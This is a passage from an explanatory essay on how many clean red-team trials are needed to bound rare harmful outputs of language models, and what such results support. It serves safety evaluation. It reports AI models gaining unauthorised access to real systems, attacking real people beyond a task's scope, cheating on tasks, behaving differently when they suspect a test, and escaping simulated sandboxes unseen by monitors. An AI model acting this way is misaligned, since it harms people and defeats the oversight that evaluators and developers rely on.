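Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the opposite case, in which the prompt is random and the model always gives its most likely answer. They used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and prompts of random tokens of a certain kind, such as English words. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times per kind of prompt, and they chose tokens with probabilities between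 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

Two versions of importance sampling, which searched for prompts that triggered the token, gave the best results. Another method, in effect a sigma calculation, fitted a normal curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score, then calculated the chance that the token would score highest. It did only slightly better than giving the same answer for every token, even though Wu and Hilton had adjusted the formula to fit the true probabilities as well as possible.

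They also point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if the evaluator can calculate weights that correct for how much more often the red team's prompts occur in testing than in use.

#### When the search finds nothing

If a search for triggering prompts finds none, the estimated rate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this often happens for the rarest tokens. Their alternative works on the model's internal activations instead of its prompts, and approaches the event in stages. Each stage keeps the activations that come closest to triggering the event, makes varied copies of them and raises the threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each stage. Fifteen stages that each kept half would give an estimate of 1 in 32,768, close to the one-sided 4-sigma rate,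 without requiring a rare event at any single stage.

The varied copies have to resemble activations that real prompts would produce, and the method relies on a fitted approximation to identify those that do. When overestimates and underestimates carried roughly equal penalties, the method beat the strongest earlier one on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate, which is the error a safety evaluator would usually prefer.

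The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues for methods that don't need to find a bad prompt. In its example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 measurements of it are all too large. If each is too large 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. Without independence, the probability could be much higher, reaching 1% if all 20 are always too large at the same time.

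The Center accepts that its layer-by-layer version of this idea has serious flaws. For example, if one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no value and the next recomputes it and compares the two, the values always match, but a calculation that treats them as independent gives a 50% chance of a match. The Center also reports that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling, and Wu and Hilton's experiments, from the same organisation, had the same result.

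The reason it gives for continuing is that a model might behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. Such a model would probably make occasional mistakes, and even a rough estimate of a tiny probability might reveal them. But if the model misbehaved only on a particular prompt that the red team couldn't produce, an estimate based on the red team's prompts would miss that behavior.

### What the methods require

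Most of these methods need access to the model's weights to build the proposal or search for prompts. They also need the probability of each sampled output under both the target and the proposal. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only the ability to write the start of the model's reply and see its output probabilities.

They need an accurate grader too, because a false flag distorts the estimate far more in importance sampling than in ordinary counting. In the first example, harmless outputs make up 80% of the proposal's outputs and nearly 100% of the target's, so their average weight is about 1.25. A harmful output has a weight of 0.000158. One false flag among 1,000 outputs would therefore typically add 0.00125 to the estimate, which is 39 times the true rate. People should review the flagged outputs with the largest weights first.

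### What an outside evaluator can do

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers can still reweight the prompts, because they decide how to sample them and know their probabilities. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, where "five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They replaced the names and numbers in school-level problems with blanks and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem.

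The failures followed patterns. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Kim and colleagues started with random versions of a problem, repeatedly shifted the sampling toward values that appeared in failures, and weighted the results to estimate the failure rate under the original distribution. They kept the original distribution as 10% to 50% of the sampling mix to limit the size of the weights.

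The largest reduction in samples was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, but most were below tenfold. For the 156-fold result, Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when the majority vote over 16 sampled answers was wrong, which removes most random errors. With eight votes the reduction fell to 2.75-fold, and with four to 1.06-fold. Red-team evaluators usually care about a single harmful answer, so their reductions will probably be closer to the low end unless harm follows equally clear patterns.

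The method also needs some failures before it can adjust its sampling. If the failure rate is 1 in 31,574, ten rounds of 1,000 prompts have a 73% chance of producing none, in which case the sampling never shifts. Most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues could estimate precisely were higher, around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

#### Stratified sampling

A simpler option is stratified sampling. The evaluator divides prompts into categories whose shares of real use are known, tests the riskier categories more heavily, and averages the results using the true shares. Suppose 1% of prompts fall into a high-risk category with a harm rate of 1 in 400, and the other 99% have a harm rate of 1 in 150,000. The overall rate is

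0.01 × 1/400 + 0.99 × 1/150,000 = 0.0000316,

which is almost exactly the one-sided 4-sigma rate. For a standard error of 10%, the most efficient split puts 16% of the trials in the high-risk category and needs about 935,000 trials instead of 3.2 million. The evaluator has to guess the two harm rates in advance to choose this split, but a poor guess only makes the estimate less precise, not biased.

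Stratified sampling doesn't reduce the number of clean trials needed to bound the overall rate. If no trial fails, the 95% upper bound on that rate is three times the largest ratio of a category's share of use to its number of trials. The bound is lowest when each category gets trials in proportion to its share. Splitting 94,600 clean trials equally between the two categories gives an overall bound of about 1 in 16,000, twice as high as with random sampling, but lowers the bound for the high-risk category alone from about 1 in 316 to 1 in 15,800.

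## What a clean red-team result allows an evaluator to claim

A harm rate so low that it takes 94,600 clean trials to rule out can still mean many failures in use. Over a billion uses like the trials, a model would fail about 63,000 times at the two-sided 4-sigma rate and about 32,000 times at the one-sided rate. At a billion uses a day, the one-sided rate would mean a failure every 2.7 seconds on average.

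The table shows the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run, multiplied by a billion uses. The sample sizes in the first two rows are those of AdvBench and the largest suite Kaur audited.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Failures per billion uses at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 1.4 million |
| 94,600 | 1 in 31,574 | 32,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

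The last column gives an upper limit, and the model might never fail at all. How much that limit matters depends on the harm. Thirty-two thousand rude replies in a billion would be a nuisance, but the same number of replies that helped someone build a weapon would be a disaster. If even one failure is too many, the evaluator might want 95% confidence that the chance of no failures in a billion uses is at least 95%. This requires showing that the failure rate is no more than about 1 in 19.5 billion, which takes about 58 billion trials without a failure.

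### A bound covers only what the evaluator sampled

This arithmetic assumes that uses in deployment resemble the test trials. Kaur argues that this assumption is necessary. Suppose harm occurs only on one kind of prompt, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of deployment. The test will probably be clean, yet the harm rate in deployment could be close to 100%. So a clean run on one distribution of prompts puts no upper bound on the harm rate under another, unless the evaluator assumes some link between the two.

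An evaluator can express such an assumption as a number. If no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployment harm rate is at most c times the test harm rate, and the rule of three becomes 3c/n. With c = 10, a clean run of 2,100 prompts bounds the deployment rate at about 1 in 70, and lowering the bound to the one-sided 4-sigma rate of 1 in 31,574 takes 946,000 clean trials. If the test omits some kinds of prompt, the evaluator has to add their share of deployment prompts to the bound. The total can stay below the 4-sigma rate only if that share is itself below 1 in 31,574, which seems hard for anyone to know.

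Kaur also compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and another popular suite called HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur scored the similarity of prompts in two ways, by their wording and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. Prompts from the same benchmark had a similarity to one another of 0.18 and 0.19 on the two measures, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so running both does not amount to sampling real use.

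This gap is less serious than it looks, because the queries come from ordinary use and few ordinary users are trying to get harmful output. Kaur points out that an adversarial benchmark could be far from ordinary queries but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether the benchmarks resemble them, and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the benchmarks. A similarity score also can't be converted into the factor c.

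If attacks are a small share of use, a clean result on an adversarial suite can support a stronger claim about overall use than the suite's size suggests. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is hostile, and hostile prompts resemble the 2,100 in a suite that the model passed without a failure. At 95% confidence, the model fails on at most 1 in 701 hostile prompts, so these add at most one failure per 701,000 uses. That is about 1/22 of the one-sided 4-sigma rate. But the evaluator still has to bound failures on the other 999 in every 1,000 prompts, and the hostile share can rise quickly.

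#### The rest of the test conditions

A clean result also applies only to the model version, safeguards and tools that the evaluator tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version can't catch failures that arise earlier in development, when the company may already be using the model internally. A bound on the released version's failure rate doesn't apply to those earlier versions.

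Rare failures can also depend on very specific conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four happened in security tests built by one outside partner. In these tests, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

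Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed the model could have had internet access. If each incident counts as one failure, the rate is 1 in 47,000, which is rarer than either 4-sigma rate. A random sample of 2,100 of those transcripts would have had a 96% chance of missing all three. The search left out a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as severe, a rate of 1 in 120 million. This rate is about 2,600 times lower mainly because the second search included so many transcripts in which this failure was unlikely or impossible.

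### Attackers who search for a weak point

A harm rate treats each use as a random draw, but attackers change the wording until something works, try again, and tell others. The Alignment Research Center suggests viewing a red team as a process that generates inputs and has some probability of hitting a catastrophic one. Attackers have their own probability of hitting one, and the Center notes that they may search with more resources than the developer did.

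Suppose every prompt in a test has a 1 in 31,574 chance of producing harm, which is the one-sided 4-sigma rate. An attacker who repeats one of them needs about 21,900 tries for an even chance of success. But rewording can raise a prompt's probability by orders of magnitude, and an attacker who finds a wording that works half the time needs only a try or two. If that wording spreads and people use it 100,000 times, it will cause about 50,000 failures, more than a billion random uses would cause at the 4-sigma rate.

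For deliberate attacks, the effort needed to break the model is often more informative than a failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured how long its testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, but the testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way. A fixed set of old prompts could have given zero failures for both generations, which would have shown neither the improvement nor the remaining weaknesses.

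### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, so its harm rate in testing may not match its rate in use. Such suspicion is now very common in at least some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on its tests of models before release. In 96% of episodes in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

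A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic says it audited transcripts using tools that read the model's internal state, and found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of them. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, an evaluator can't correct a harm rate for the effect of awareness.

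The evaluator also cannot assume that models always behave better when told they are being tested. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one rather obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative.

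OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they tested did worse in safety evaluations than on comparable decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction. Stating that the agent was under evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective of the evaluation and naming an incorrect one shifted performance substantially in opposite directions. This may explain the apparent conflict with peralice's result, because a line about measuring "agent behaviour" reveals part of the objective.

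Suppose, pessimistically, that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, suspects one in 96% of trials, and never suspects one in deployment. Only 4% of the trials then resemble deployment, so 94,600 clean trials count as about 3,800, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 31,574 to about 1 in 1,260. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials helps. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, and a model might also suspect tests in ordinary use, which would reduce the difference between its behaviour in tests and in deployment.

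Failures under test are harder to dismiss. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI security test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. In replications, it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

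### What a skilled campaign is worth

Attackers adapt, so the red team should too. A whole adaptive campaign then counts as one trial. To run a second trial, the team has to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

If a single campaign fails to break the model, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 95%. After 20 failed campaigns, the bound is still 13.9%. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 failed campaigns. A 1% rate would matter because 100 equally skilled attackers would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

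Kaur shows that a campaign can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts if the evaluator already knows how well the campaign separates unsafe models from safe ones. Suppose a campaign fails to break 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. A failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds, so this is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits.

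An evaluator who began with even odds would put the probability that the model is unsafe at 10% after one red-team campaign that found no failures, 1.2% after two and 0.14% after three. Getting as much evidence from fixed prompts as from one such campaign (3.17 bits) would take about 4,400 clean trials if unsafe models fail once in 1,000 trials and safe ones half as often. It would take about 139,000 if unsafe models fail at the one-sided 4-sigma rate and safe ones again fail half as often.

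The table compares several procedures, all with clean results. The rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

| Procedure | Success against unsafe models | Success against safe models | Trials | Odds of "unsafe" fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 1.3 |
| Discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| Discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 3 | 729 |
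| Campaign that breaks nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |

The last row illustrates Kaur's argument against judging a red team by its attack success rate. Those five campaigns provide less evidence than one discriminating campaign, because an attack that works on almost every model gives little information about any particular one. If it worked equally often on both kinds of model, its failure would give no information.

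#### Why the campaign needs a control

To measure the first success rate, the evaluator needs a positive control, a reference model that definitely has the dangerous behaviour. If the red team can't break the control, its failure to break the target means very little. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The second rate is harder to measure because it requires a model that the evaluator already knows to be acceptable.

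A few control runs aren't enough to establish how strongly a failed campaign counts as evidence of safety. Suppose the team breaks the unsafe control in nine of ten campaigns and the safe one in one of ten. At those observed rates, a failed campaign divides the odds that a system is unsafe by 9. But the 95% lower bound on the unsafe control's rate is 61%, and the 95% upper bound on the safe control's rate is 39%. At those bounds, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. With 90 successes in 100 campaigns against the unsafe control and 10 in 100 against the safe one, the factor at the 95% bounds rises to 5.1, but that takes 200 campaigns.

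The control also has to resemble the target. If the target hides its behaviour when it detects signs of a test and the control does not, the measured 90% is too high, and the failed campaign is weaker evidence than the formula implies. Even with a perfect control, a failed campaign can't give a harm rate, because it tests whether this kind of expert can break the model, not how often a billion ordinary conversations go wrong.

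### How to report a clean run

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries. The form below is shorter but adds entries for the model version, missed harm, and whether the model suspected it was being tested. The example is invented and uses 2,100 prompts in 210 families of ten.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm and grading rule | Usable instructions for one named type of fraud; two reviewers read every flagged response |
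| Model and safeguards | Release version, normal safeguards on |
| Source of the prompts | Written by the red team, not sampled from real use |
| Trial | One prompt with one response |
| Trials and failures | 2,100 and 0 |
| 95% upper bound from the raw counts | 1 in 701 |
| Bound allowing for related prompts | About 1 in 490 (beta-binomial model, assumed ρ = 0.1) |
| Bound allowing for missed harm as well | About 1 in 390 (80% sensitivity) |
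| Positive control | A version without safety training failed on 630 of the same prompts |
| Suspicion of a test | Mentioned in 12% of transcripts |
| Fixed before the run | Sample size, grading rule, and a target of less than 1 in 300 |

A poor report of this run would be:

> The model gave no harmful responses to 2,100 adversarial prompts and is therefore safe against misuse.

A sound one would be:

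> On 2,100 prompts written by our red team, we confirmed no harmful responses from the release version with its normal safeguards. Allowing for related prompts and harmful responses we may have missed, we estimate a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 390 on the rate of harmful responses to prompts like these. The result doesn't bound the rate for other prompts or for attackers who adapt, and the test is far too small to assess rates near 1 in 30,000.

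A clean run can support a stronger claim about common harms than about rare ones. If the 2,100 trials were independent, a clean run would divide the odds of a 1% harm rate versus a 0.5% rate by about 39,000. It would divide the odds of a 0.1% rate versus a 0.05% rate by only 2.9.

The same calculation works for exact counts from real tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of one test, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people or organisations. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. The observed rate is 20.9%, and if the runs were independent, the exact 95% interval is 10% to 36%.

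Even the low end of the interval is more than 3,000 times the one-sided 4-sigma rate, so 43 runs were enough to show that the failure was common in this setting. They could not have shown that it was rare, because even if all 43 had been clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 6.7%, or 1 in 15. The interval applies to this task under these conditions, not to a released model with its safeguards on.

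### When testing cannot carry the claim

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered requirements such as no more than one failure in a billion hours for aircraft control systems. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

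They also showed how little a clean record predicts. An evaluator who starts with no strong prior beliefs and sees a system run for some time without failing should expect only about an even chance that it will run for the same time again. The equivalent for red-team trials follows from a uniform prior on the harm rate. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

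After 94,600 clean trials, the chance that the next 94,600 are clean is 50%, and the chance that the next billion are clean is about 1 in 10,600. A less pessimistic prior would raise both chances, but the evaluator would have to justify that prior on grounds other than the test.

Littlewood and Strigini examined the other evidence engineers offer, such as reliability improving as developers fix faults, good engineering practice, and calculations from the reliability of a system's parts. They concluded that combining these sources can support stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims strong enough to meet the most demanding requirements.

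One way around the difficulty is to require less of the model by adding a second safeguard. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful outputs. If the model produces harm less than once in 316 uses, harm gets through less than once in 31,600, which meets the one-sided 4-sigma target. The evaluator would need about 946 clean trials of the model and 299 known harmful outputs that the filter all blocks, or about 1,250 tests instead of 94,600. (Each bound has its own 5% chance of error, so the combined claim has only 90% confidence.)

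The filter has to block 99% of the harmful outputs this model actually produces. A disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the filter, and if the two always failed together, the filter would add no protection. Littlewood and Strigini likewise warned, in discussing backup software, that separately written programs can't be assumed to fail independently. Testing the filter on successful attacks against the model is therefore much more informative than testing it on harmful text in general.

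Monitors that watch AI agents are another such layer, and recent measurements are discouraging. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技 describes one experiment in which models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes (restricted environments meant to contain them) while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which it refused. A monitor that misses 45% of attempts would cut the rate of harm by only about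 half. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

A staged release provides evidence that red-team tests can't, because the prompts come from real users. If a developer checks the first million uses with a grader that catches 80% of failures, and reviewers confirm none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 267,000, assuming the uses are independent. Any failure harms real people, so a staged release suits harms that are limited and reversible. The evidence also covers only the early users, and determined attackers may come later.

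For the most severe harms, developers have begun to publish arguments that combine many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm in several situations. One limitation it lists is that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. The headline claims use words such as "unlikely" rather than numbers, so a reader can't use them to calculate a harm rate and compare it with a 4-sigma target.

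Kaur leaves open how to combine such different kinds of evidence. Kaur is firm, however, that an evaluator who suspects a harm is too rare for any feasible test to rule out should state in the report that clean results can't certify that category, and should name the other evidence the developer is relying on.
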